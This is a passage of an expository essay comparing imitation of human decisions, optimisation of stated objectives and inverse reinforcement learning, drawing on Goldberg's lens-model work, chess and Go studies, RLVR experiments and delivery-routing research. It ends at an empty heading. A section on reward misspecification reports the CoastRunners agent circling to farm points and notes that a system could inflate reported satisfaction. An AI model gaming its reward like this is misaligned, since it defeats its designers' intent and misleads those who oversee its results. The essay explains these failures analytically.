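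Goldberg credited the idea to earlier researchers. In 1961 Yntema and Torgerson reported an experiment in which people learned to judge 180 combinations of size, shape and colour. One person's judgements had a correlation of 0.84 with the right answers, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A linear model of that person's judgements reached 0.89, even though the true rule was not linear. In 1963 Bowman applied similar reasoning to managers, whose decisions he thought suffered more from inconsistency than from bias.

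Goldberg's own test used 29 clinical psychologists and 861 psychiatric patients. The psychologists saw each patient's scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Because the patients already had a diagnosis, Goldberg could check both the psychologists' ratings and the models fitted to those ratings against it. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's had 0.31. The gain was small but consistent, with 25 of the 29 models doing better than the psychologist they were based on. When Goldberg fitted the models to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they still did better than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

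The lens model equation shows when to expect this. Psychologists named it after Egon Brunswik's picture of a person who sees the world through a lens of imperfect cues. It breaks down a judge's accuracy, r_a, which is the correlation between the judgements and the outcomes:

r_a = G R_e R_s + C √(1 − R_e²) √(1 − R_s²).

- R_e is the correlation between the outcomes and the best weighted sum of the cues. It measures how predictable the world is.
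- R_s is the correlation between the judgements and the weighted sum that best fits them. It measures how consistently the judge applies a linear rule.
- G is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is high if the judge gives the cues roughly the right weights.
- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge's departures from the linear rule tend to be right.

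Replacing the judge with the model makes R_s equal to 1, because the model always follows its own rule. The second term of the equation is then zero, so the model's accuracy is G R_e. With G = 0.8, R_e = 0.6, R_s = 0.7 and C = 0, the judge's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.34, and the model's is 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48. The model weights the cues the same way the judge does, and gains 0.14 by applying those weights consistently.

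With a positive C, the judge gets some of this back. In the same example, the judge would match the model at a C of about 0.25 and beat it above that. Goldberg's averages were G = 0.68, R_e = 0.46, R_s = 0.77 and C = 0.08. The model therefore gained about 0.07 from perfect consistency but lost about 0.05 by dropping the psychologists' useful departures from the linear rule, which left the small gain that Goldberg found.

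The two arguments for copying people are hard to combine. The first is that a record of human decisions contains knowledge that nobody has managed to put into a formula. The second is that a copy is useful because it leaves out whatever its formula doesn't fit. A weighted sum fitted to a psychologist's judgments leaves out the slips she makes when tired, but also her insight that two mild symptoms are alarming in combination.

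Goldberg also found a way to reduce the slips while keeping more of the insight. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists gave a correlation of 0.35, which was better than the typical model. Fitting a model to those averages lowered the correlation to 0.33. Averaging had already removed much of the inconsistency, so the model had less of it left to remove and still lost the useful departures. The drawback of averaging is that every psychologist has to rate every patient.

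All of these figures are well below those reached by formulas based on outcome data. A formula that added three of the questionnaire scores and subtracted two others reached 0.44, and the best weighted sum reached 0.46. Goldberg recommended models of judges only when nobody has reliable information about outcomes.

An improper linear model is a weighted sum whose weights are not fitted to the outcomes, such as a model of a judge or a sum that gives every cue equal weight. In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979), Robyn Dawes argued that such models generally predict better than intuition does, and that equal weights do remarkably well. If so, much of the benefit of modelling an expert could come from knowing which cues to look at and whether each one counts for or against, rather than from the expert's precise weights.

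Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 individual judgements. The average accuracy was 0.55 for the judges and 0.64 for models of them. The version published in 2008 under the same title covers 249 tasks. The models' figure was calculated by multiplying G by R_e, not by testing the models on new cases, which Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge is the only real test. A more recent review of 31 studies, *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, warns that earlier reviews did not properly correct for measurement error and similar problems, which may have biased their estimates.

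Karelaia and Hogarth also found that replacing the judge helped more when outcomes were predictable, when judges were inconsistent or inexperienced, and when the experimenter provided the cues instead of leaving judges to work them out. The average C was 0.17 in tasks with experts and 0.03 in tasks with novices, so experts seem to know more that a weighted sum can't express. Amazon's drivers and the transport company's planners are experienced and gather many of their own cues, so on this evidence a simple copy would improve least on people like them.

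### Majority votes and chess

A neural network can represent exceptions that a weighted sum can't, so it should be able to keep more of what experts know. It can also learn their mistakes in more detail. Whether it can still make better decisions than the experts depends on how their mistakes are distributed.

Suppose five experts answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least three of them are, and the probability of that is

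10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68.

The vote is therefore right 68% of the time, although no single expert manages more than 60%. With 25 such experts, that would rise to about 85%.

Combining people's judgments does not cancel errors that everyone shares. If all the experts learned the same wrong answer to one question in five, their majority could be right at most 80% of the time, however many of them voted. A vote can even be less accurate than a single expert. On questions that mislead people, so that each expert is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time. Models of judges have the same weakness. Goldberg quoted a warning from Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception about a cue, the model will misuse the cue too. The evidence from hiring and courts bears on how often people share errors in practice.

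Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Transcendence* that a neural network can work like this kind of vote without anyone designing it to. They trained networks to predict the next move in games from Lichess, an online chess site, using only games by players below a certain rating. The networks received the moves as text, without the board or the rules, and were not trained to win.

A network that perfectly copies a group of players learns how often the group plays each move. If it plays moves with those frequencies, it can't outperform the best player, because its expected result in each position is the average of the players' results, which is never higher than the highest of those results. Zhang and colleagues prove this for the case where every player contributes equally to the data in every position.

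The result changes if the network favours its most probable move. Programmers control this with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the network plays each move as often as the players did, and near 0 it almost always plays the most common one. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, and the other 60% are split evenly among ten different blunders. At a temperature of 1, the network blunders 60% of the time. Near 0, it almost always plays the best move, because only 6% of players chose each blunder. This can work even when the network copies a single player, if that player's mistakes are random.

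The chess results fit the theory. A network trained on games by players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of about 1450 to 1500 when the temperature was close to zero, and one trained on games by players rated up to 1300 also reached about 1500. Zhang and colleagues measured these ratings in 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its weaker settings. The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the first network's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. One would expect this if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders.

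A third network, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that stronger players make less varied mistakes, so a vote cancels fewer of them. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, the players' moves did become less varied as the rating limit rose. But both successful networks ended up near 1500, so another possibility is that networks of this size, playing without a board, can't get much beyond that rating by this method.

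Zhang and colleagues found that the networks removed errors from human play, but found no evidence that they discovered ideas beyond the reach of strong human players. A network trained on weak players may also repeat a bad move that most of them prefer, and a low temperature makes it repeat that move more consistently.

A low temperature also removes choices that are rare for a good reason. A model given only the time of day can't distinguish the commuter's direct drives on school holidays from slips. At a low temperature it takes the detour every day, which matches the commuter more often overall but is wrong on every holiday. Giving the model the school calendar would correct this, but when a choice depends on knowledge that nobody has written down, there may be no similar data to add.

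### Copying human labels

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in *How common is imitation?* (2016) that copying people was a dominant way of training machine-learning systems, although few researchers thought of their work that way. For example, object-recognition programs copy the people who labelled the pictures, translation programs copy translators, and speech-transcription programs copy transcribers.

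Tasks like labelling images are good for copying because nobody has a formula for what makes something a picture of a dog, and a competent person's answer is usually close to what the program's user wants. Labellers' mistakes are also partly random, so a model trained on many labellers can average some of them out. It is much less clear that a delivery driver's route defines a good route the way a person's label defines a picture of a dog, because a company can also measure fuel, hours and late parcels.

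Christiano's point was partly about safety, but it included a prediction about usefulness. He thought imitation might stop working for more ambitious systems, and developers would then replace it or add something to it. Games were already an exception in 2016. Go programs had learned from experts' moves, but game-playing programs generally optimised an objective that came with the game, since the rules determine who wins.

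## The case for optimising a stated objective

In March 2016 a program called AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, at the board game Go. The AI company DeepMind had trained it first to copy expert players and then to improve by playing against itself. In 2017 DeepMind built a new version without the copying step, and it was much stronger. People who favour optimising a stated objective often point to this result. They think a system should learn from the results of its own decisions and use human behaviour as a starting point at most.

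### Go without human games

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, a program that had the rules of Go but no human games and began by playing random moves. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability p(a) for every move a, along with a forecast v of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Before each move, a search program uses the network to explore 1,600 continuations, returning more often to moves that lead to good forecasts. Each move's share of the visits becomes its new probability, t(a). Moves chosen using t(a) are usually much stronger than moves chosen using p(a).

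When a game ends, the rules determine the result z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to make this quantity as small as possible over positions from recent games:

(z − v)² − Σ t(a) log p(a).

(The full formula also has a small penalty on large network weights.) The first part improves the forecast. The second part is the imitation sum with a minus sign, so AlphaGo Zero also learns by copying. But it copies its own search, which gets better as the network does, while a record of human games remains only as good as its players.

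In three days the program played 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it had overtaken the version that beat Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. Part of the gain came from a better network design, so for a fairer comparison Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves in a large collection of human games. They then tested both networks on professional games that neither had trained on.

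| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Human games, 3 days of training | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 3 days of training | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, larger network, 40 days of training | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The self-taught player beat the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training, so the better predictor of human moves was the weaker player. The self-taught networks were nevertheless better at predicting who would win, on a scale where forecasting even odds every time would score 0.25. (The paper's text has this the other way round, but these are the figures in its table. The human-trained network also gave the result only a hundredth of the usual weight in training, so this part of the comparison is less even.)

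Disagreeing with professionals isn't in itself a sign of skill. AlphaGo Zero started with random moves, which rarely match a professional's, and came to agree with professionals about half the time as it improved. It rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play. At one stage the one it played most was the 3-3 invasion, which it later dropped for a variation new to human players.

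The blogger Gavin went further, arguing from the same figures that professionals must choose inferior moves at least half the time, since AlphaGo Zero plays far better than any human and disagrees with them on about half of their moves. Gavin added that experts in messier fields probably do worse. But a Go position often has several moves of similar value, so two players can choose differently and both be right. Even the network trained to copy people failed to predict 46% of the professionals' moves, no doubt partly because professionals differ from one another.

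The evidence that human games are unnecessary is stronger than the evidence that they do harm. AlphaGo Master, a version that used the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games, beat top professionals 60–0 online. AlphaGo Zero then beat Master by 89 games to 11. Starting from human games may have held Master back, but Master also relied on hand-designed descriptions of the board, and the match can't show how much each affected the result.

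Go is also unusually well suited to this approach. The program can play millions of games without harming anyone, and the rules determine who won. Even so, the developers had to choose the scoring rules with some care. The rules people normally use do not give a well-defined score if a game stops before the players have settled the boundaries of their territory, so the developers trained AlphaGo Zero under stricter rules that computers can apply to any position.

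### Learning from consequences

David Silver, the paper's first author, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, later argued for extending this approach well beyond games. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that developers have already used most of the human data that could improve a strong system, or soon will. The data also can't contain theorems and inventions that nobody has thought of yet.

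Silver and Sutton's second objection to human data is to people judging a system's output before seeing its consequences. If an expert rates a cake recipe that nobody has baked, the system can't learn that an odd-looking recipe tastes wonderful. They call this prejudgement, and they think it caps performance because the system never discovers strategies that its judges undervalue. They would instead use what they call grounded rewards, which measure what happens afterwards. People can still provide these rewards, for example by eating the cake and reporting that it was good. For a delivery company, the approach would mean training on fuel use, late parcels and complaints instead of on a planner's opinion of the route.

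Copying can also preserve mistakes that a whole society shares. Silver and Sutton imagine a system trained on expert answers from 5,000 years ago, which might explain physical events in terms of spirits. One trained on answers from 300 years ago might use Newton's mechanics. People got past these stages by making predictions and running experiments, and a system that learns only their conclusions can't do the same. The chess networks that beat the players they copied filtered out only the blunders that varied from player to player, so they don't show that copying can correct shared mistakes.

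A system that optimises an objective can still start from human examples. One of Silver and Sutton's main examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error, using a proof checker to identify which ones worked.

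### Whether a language model has a goal

Sutton took a stronger position in Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 podcast interview *Richard Sutton*, saying that large language models mimic people and have no goal. He follows the computer scientist John McCarthy in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. A goal makes some actions right and others wrong, since the right action is the one that brings reward. A language model learns what a person said in a given situation, but nothing in that training defines whether the model's own response is right.

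Patel suggested that predicting the next word is a goal. Sutton answered, "That's not a goal. It doesn't change the world." The model's predictions don't affect the text it is predicting. Sutton was also sceptical of using imitation as a first stage. He said that starting from human knowledge didn't have to be bad in principle, but that in practice researchers had always become attached to it and been overtaken by methods that learned from experience. AlphaGo Master only partly fits this history, because it started from human games and still beat every professional it played.

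Patel replied that a language model could hardly predict trillions of words of human writing without a model of the world that people were writing about. Sutton disagreed, arguing that a language model can predict what a person would say but not what will happen.

One can extend Patel's reply from the world to people's goals. A model that has to predict the commuter's route on school days, holidays and sick days, and then the routes of ten thousand other commuters, will do better if it represents where each of them needs to be. The imitation sum doesn't require the model to represent goals, but doing so improves the sum whenever the record is too varied for memorised habits to predict well. Text on the internet is about as varied as a record can be, so language models probably represent a good deal about what people want.

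However, a model can represent a goal without pursuing it. A model that predicts weak chess players well has to predict their blunders, and it will play those blunders if it acts on its predictions, even if it also represents that the players want to win. So a narrower version of Sutton's complaint still holds, which is that imitation does not train a model to choose the action that achieves the goal over the one a person would have taken.

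Patel also pointed out that some language models now train on more than text. A model that won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad seems to have the goal of getting problems right. Sutton accepted that such a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but thought mathematics was a special case because a program can compute the consequences of a mathematical step, but has to learn those of a physical action from experience.

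### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

The training Patel had in mind has two stages. A model first learns to imitate human text by predicting it. It then attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions with a known result or coding tasks with automatic tests. It gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Researchers call this second stage reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the model DeepSeek-R1 made it famous.

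The second stage clearly raises scores, but researchers disagree about whether it adds new abilities or only makes a model produce its best solutions more often, when it could already produce them after imitation.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by letting models try each problem many times. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

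pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts is ordinary accuracy when k = 1, but with k in the hundreds it measures how many problems the model can solve at all. Models did better after reinforcement learning when they had one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one maths benchmark, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems before reinforcement learning than after it, given 128 attempts at each.

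Training can raise a model's average accuracy while shrinking the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a model solves problem A in 30% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. Its average accuracy is 16%, and in 256 attempts it will almost certainly solve both. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and B once in 10,000 attempts. Average accuracy has nearly tripled, to 45%, but the model now has only a 2.5% chance of solving B in 256 attempts. During training, the model usually makes only about eight attempts at each problem before it is adjusted. At a 2% success rate, all eight attempts at B fail 85% of the time. Training then has no success on B to reinforce, but it keeps shifting the model towards whatever works on A.

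Lucky guesses don't explain the original models' results. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to 25 school maths problems that the original model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and found at least one valid argument for 24 of them. They also found that a small model could learn to solve new problems by training on solutions written by a stronger model. This is imitation, so in their comparison copying a better teacher extended a model's range more than optimising did. (The teacher, DeepSeek-R1, had itself learned through reinforcement learning.)

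Later work with small models points the same way. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards, and found that the original model could solve every one of them within 64 attempts. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a model with a billion parameters through 13 stages of training. Its accuracy on the first attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Since it could already solve 94.5% of the problems within 256 attempts at the start, they conclude that it already had the knowledge. But the share it could solve within 256 attempts also rose, to 96.9%. This is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues saw, and it doesn't fit so neatly with the idea that training only selects among answers the model could already produce.

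Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that the range of solvable problems usually shrinks, but attribute this to how developers run the training. A problem that the model solves once in eight attempts will almost certainly be solved within 256, so more training on it can't extend the model's range and can only narrow its choice of solutions. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training problems, accuracy on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems solvable in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model learned to solve some problems that the original model never had, but lost the ability to solve a larger number. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, so that the model could learn only what to avoid, its range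 on difficult benchmarks exceeded the original model's.

Two other studies report larger gains. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used artificial problems designed to require strategies the model lacked, and training in stages brought the model to a perfect score on one family of these problems. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) trained a small model for much longer than usual and improved its results by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. The artificial problems are better evidence that training can produce new strategies, because a higher score can also come from choosing better among strategies the model already had.

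The view that reinforcement learning teaches a model new skills and the view that it only strengthens existing ones may be closer than they sound. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the probability of completing a long solution is roughly the product of the probabilities of getting each step right. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, it succeeds about once in 27,000 attempts. If training raises each step to 95%, it succeeds more than once in three. The model can then solve a problem that was practically out of reach, without having learned any new kind of step. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the dispute is unresolved and the answer probably depends on the task. The survey suggests that reinforcement learning mostly selects among existing abilities where the original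 model already succeeds, and may add new ones at the edge of what the model can do.

These experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, and Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to the training methods of the time. The mathematical proofs that AI models found in 2026 don't settle the matter, because the descriptions of the models' training are too general. One model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how often pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI described it as a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics, and Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* likewise called it a language model trained for general reasoning. Neither description makes clear what the model learned from human text and what it learned by trial and error.

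Another of the proofs does suggest that selecting from known material is less limiting than it sounds. An OpenAI model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers. Mathematicians had expected a proof to need new concepts, but this one connected ideas they already knew, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

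### When the objective leaves something out

A proof checker and the rules of Go capture nearly everything their users want from a result. Total distance leaves out more of what the transport company wanted, which is why its planners kept rearranging the shortest plans. They could fix a plan before drivers followed it. A system that acts on its own carries out whatever scores best on its objective without that check, including anything its designers forgot to rule out.

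In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* a program that researchers had trained to play CoastRunners, a motorboat racing video game. The aim is to finish the course quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the way, and the researchers used the score as the reward. The program found a lagoon where it could drive in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it crashed into other boats, caught fire and went the wrong way round the course, it scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

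The score had seemed a reasonable substitute for racing well because the two went together when people played. That was because people were trying to win the race. The scoring rules did not require good racing, and a program that searched only for points found a way to score highly without it. A program that copied human players would probably have scored less but finished the race.

The same gap exists in a milder form when answers can be checked. The reward for a maths problem depends on the final answer, so a bad argument that happens to end in the right number earns the same reward as a valid one. When Yue and colleagues read the trained model's solutions to 25 problems that it rarely got right, they found no valid argument for two of them. The original model had one such problem out of 25, so training hadn't clearly made this worse.

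Grounded rewards don't remove the difficulty either. Silver and Sutton suggest that a health assistant could learn from signals such as resting heart rate and hours of sleep. But a beta blocker lowers a healthy person's resting heart rate without making them any fitter, and sleeping pills lengthen sleep. An assistant that optimised these measurements could still give bad advice, even though they are real consequences of that advice. Silver and Sutton also observe that earlier reinforcement learning did not progress from games with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many vague rewards.

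Their answer is to keep revising the objective. A second neural network would combine the measured signals into a reward, and users would say how satisfied they were with the results. If the assistant's patients slept longer but complained of drowsiness, the network would change how much sleep counted. The assistant would optimise the current reward, while the reward itself would change to improve users' satisfaction. Silver and Sutton argue that people would show concern long before a machine turned all the Earth's resources into paperclips, as in the well-known thought experiment, and that the reward would change in response. They compare these revisions to the way people adjust the targets they set for one another, and admit that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

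Correcting the objective works well when somebody notices the problem quickly and the damage is small. Anyone who watched the boat for a minute could see what was wrong, and fixing the reward took only some computing time. A delivery company that optimised fuel would hear about missed lunch breaks within days, but a customer who got tired of inconvenient deliveries might leave months later without giving a reason. Silver and Sutton concede that systems which act on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, so correction gets harder just as mistakes do more damage. Once satisfaction is the target, a system may also find ways to raise reported satisfaction without doing the job better.

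A designer who revises the objective also discovers its omissions one failure at a time. The company's old plans already reflected lunch breaks and awkward customers before anyone wrote an objective, but a designer who starts by minimising kilometres and waits for complaints makes no use of those plans.

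## The case for inferring the objective from choices

The transport company's old plans are also evidence of what its planners wanted. Suppose they regularly sent a van 3 km out of its way to reach a bakery before noon. A program that copied them would keep the 3 km detour, and one that minimised distance would give up the early delivery. A program that worked out the reason for the detour could look for a plan that reaches the bakery before noon with only 1 km of extra driving. People who favour inferring the objective want programs to work out from past choices what people were trying to achieve, and then to pursue it, if possible better than those people did.

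Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning when the choices are a series of actions. They usually call it inverse optimisation when each choice is a complete solution, such as a delivery route. The program then looks for the costs that the route would minimise.

### Why a reward might carry over better than a policy

Ng and Russell favoured inferring a reward instead of a policy because they considered the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). They did not present this as a finding. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it a presupposition of all reinforcement learning and conclude that learning the reward is natural when nobody can write it down.

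Abbeel and Ng's example was motorway driving. A driver balances speed, a safe following distance, staying clear of the kerb and of pedestrians, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a dislike of changing lanes too often. They could drive competently and easily demonstrate it, but they doubted that they could specify how much each of these should count.

They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features that the designer lists in advance, such as being in the right-hand lane or having just hit another car:

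R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

The designer knows the features φ but not the weights w. The total reward depends only on how much of each feature a policy accumulates over time, so a policy that accumulates the same amounts as the expert earns the same reward, whatever the weights are. The program finds weights under which the expert beats every policy tried so far by the widest possible margin, finds the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list and repeats. It stops when no weights let the expert beat every policy on the list by more than a small margin. Some mixture of those policies then performs almost as well as the expert under the expert's true weights, which remain unknown.

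Abbeel and Ng tested this on a grid of 16,384 squares, divided into 64 regions, a few of which carried rewards. Their program came close to the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations. A program that repeated the expert's move wherever it had seen one, and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more. The test suited inference because Abbeel and Ng built into their program the fact that the reward depended only on the region. It had to learn 64 numbers, while the copying program had to learn a move for every square.

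One of the researchers then drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately bad. When the driver avoided collisions and preferred the right-hand lane, the program inferred a weight of −0.077 for collisions and 0.032 for that lane. When the driver tried to hit as many cars as possible, it inferred a collision weight of 0.234, and its own car then spent slightly more time in collisions than the driver's had (13.3% against 11.7%). These weights make sense, but Abbeel and Ng warned that their method does not necessarily recover the true reward. They had proved only that the resulting behaviour performs about as well as the expert's.

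### From choices to a reward

The commonest methods also include a rule for mistakes. They assume that people choose option x with probability

P(x) = exp(β r(x)) / Σ exp(β r(y)), added up over every available option y.

This is the formula for preference models with one addition, β, which sets how reliably people choose the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high β they almost always choose the best. When decisions follow one another, r(x) is the total reward a person can expect after choosing x. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applies the idea to whole sequences of decisions and was developed for records of real driving, which are noisy and imperfect. Researchers have fitted such a model to more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces from Pittsburgh taxi drivers, with the reward for each road based on features such as its type and number of lanes. The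 model could then recommend routes that used some of the drivers' tricks for avoiding traffic.

Fitting the reward means finding the values that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose the transport company's planners care about distance and late deliveries. Each kilometre lowers a plan's reward by *a* points, each late delivery lowers it by *b* points, and β is assumed to be 1. When two plans differ only in that one is 2 km shorter, the planners choose the shorter one 88% of the time. The odds are about 7.3 to 1 and the natural log of 7.3 is about 2, so 2 km lower the reward by 2 points and *a* is 1. When the planners can prevent one late delivery by driving 6 km further, they do so 80% of the time. The log of those odds is 1.4, so *b* − 6 = 1.4 and *b* is 7.4. The planners act as if a late delivery were as bad as 7.4 km of driving.

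The last step is to optimise the fitted reward. On a day with new customers, a solver using this reward would plan up to 7.4 km of extra driving to prevent a late delivery. It would apply this limit consistently, whereas the planners accepted the late delivery one time in five.

An error in β does no harm here. If the planners are more erratic than the researcher assumed, and β is really 0.5, *a* and *b* both double and the solver chooses the same plans. The assumption that the planners made a mistake one time in five is riskier. If they accepted late deliveries only when the customer had told them it didn't matter, the solver's plans would add the extra 6 km of driving for no benefit.

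*Contextual Preference Distribution Learning* (Hudson, Charlin and Frejinger, 2026) presents a model in which drivers always take the route that is best by their own costs, and routes vary because those costs vary between drivers and situations. The researchers used the model to assign drivers to riders in a simulated ride-hailing service. Its average squared error in predicting the expected cost was 1.6 to 25 times smaller than that of the leading alternatives that also allowed for risk. But the researchers had programmed the simulated drivers to choose in the way the model assumes. Real drivers also make mistakes, which the model would treat as preferences.

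### Inverse optimisation on Amazon's routes

In *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems*, Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues (2025) applied inverse optimisation to the routes from Amazon's contest. They assumed that travel between each pair of planning zones has a cost and that drivers minimise the total over their route. The initial costs were the distances between zones. Their program planned a tour using its current costs and compared it with the driver's. It then lowered the cost of legs that only the driver used and raised the cost of legs that only its own tour used.

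A general version of this method scored 0.0535, which would have come 11th among the 48 entries in the final round. Scroccaro and colleagues then improved the learning procedure and added fixed penalties for leaving a group of zones before finishing it and for jumping between zones with very different codes. People had found the patterns behind these penalties by studying the data, and some contestants had already used them. The score improved to 0.0302, which would have come second. With only a fifth of the training routes, the method scored 0.0334, which would also have come second.

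It's debatable whether the program had inferred the drivers' objective. Each leg's cost started as its distance, and the costs that changed during training changed by 28.6% on average. Scroccaro and colleagues interpret a higher cost as a sign that drivers like that leg less, but the cost doesn't show whether the reason is bad parking, a slow junction or the route that Amazon's software had suggested. If a new route includes a zone that was missing from the training data, the program has no learned cost for it and uses distance instead. The learned costs therefore don't carry over to new places, although that was the main reason for inferring an objective. Costs based on features such as parking could carry over if the record included those features.

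The Brussels group that modelled the transport company's planners compared inverse optimisation with its own method of counting which stop follows which. It simulated experts who minimised distances multiplied by random numbers between 0.8 and 1.2, so the true objective was known. Inverse optimisation gave routes slightly closer to the experts', though its lead shrank as the number of stops grew to 15. With more training examples, however, the counting method's routes were shorter when measured by the experts' altered distances. Counting was also much faster, taking about a fifth as long on problems with 50 stops as inverse optimisation took on problems with 15.

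So a method that only copied did at least as well on the objective as one designed to recover it. But the training and test plans drew their stops from the same small network, so the useful legs had usually appeared in the counting method's training data. An inferred objective should help most in unfamiliar places, which this experiment did not include.

### Three explanations for the same detour

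*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* already identified a key difficulty, which is that many rewards explain the same behaviour, and suggested choosing the one that most clearly separates the observed policy from worse ones. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several rewards often fit equally well even with unlimited data. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward never changes which action is best.

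Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identified a more serious kind of ambiguity, which arises when nobody knows how rational the person is. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, the rule that turns the reward into actions. An observer sees only the actions. For the commuter who drives past the school, at least three combinations of reward and planner predict the same detour every morning.

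| How the commuter chooses | Reward for the detour | Reward for the direct road | What a program pursuing that reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the best action | 1 | 0 | Take the detour |
| Always takes the worst action | −1 | 0 | Take the direct road |
| Takes the detour whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Take either road |

Watching the commuter for longer can't settle which objective explains their choices. Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the program already knows what the person would do in every situation, so there is nothing left to observe. Even then, they show that any reward fits the behaviour when combined with a suitable planner. Whatever the program does, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some reward it can't rule out.

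When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that this doesn't help here, if simplicity means the length of the shortest program that produces the explanation. The perverse commuter is about as simple as the rational one, since two minus signs turn one into the other. The commuter without a goal may be simpler than a realistic one, because a realistic planner has to include human biases in detail. For instance, an irrelevant number that people have just seen can change how much they are willing to pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument isn't a full proof, because it depends on using a reasonable programming language, and Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that the true explanation is more complex than the absurd ones.

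Nobody would seriously propose that the commuter hates driving to the school and always does the opposite of what they want, because people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they tend to go wrong. Mindermann and Armstrong call these normative assumptions, and argue that a program needs them too and can't get them from behaviour alone. Absurd explanations are easy to exclude, but it is much harder to decide whether the planners' extra 17 km a day was a deliberate trade-off for punctual deliveries, a habit left over from an old customer list, or some of each.

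Christiano made a similar argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagined having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations, and asked for any reasonable approximation of what that person wants. He considered even this version of the problem unsolved. The usual way to improve a model is to make its predictions more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of a person does exactly what the person does. To do better than the person, a program must discard some of the behaviour, and it can identify which parts only by using a model of human error. He therefore called the error model "the main affair".

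He made an exception for narrow tasks where people behave nearly rationally and their errors are simple. He thought inference could work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. Delivery routing is somewhere in between, because the driving is narrow but planners also balance drivers' workloads and keep customers happy.

### How wrong the error model can be

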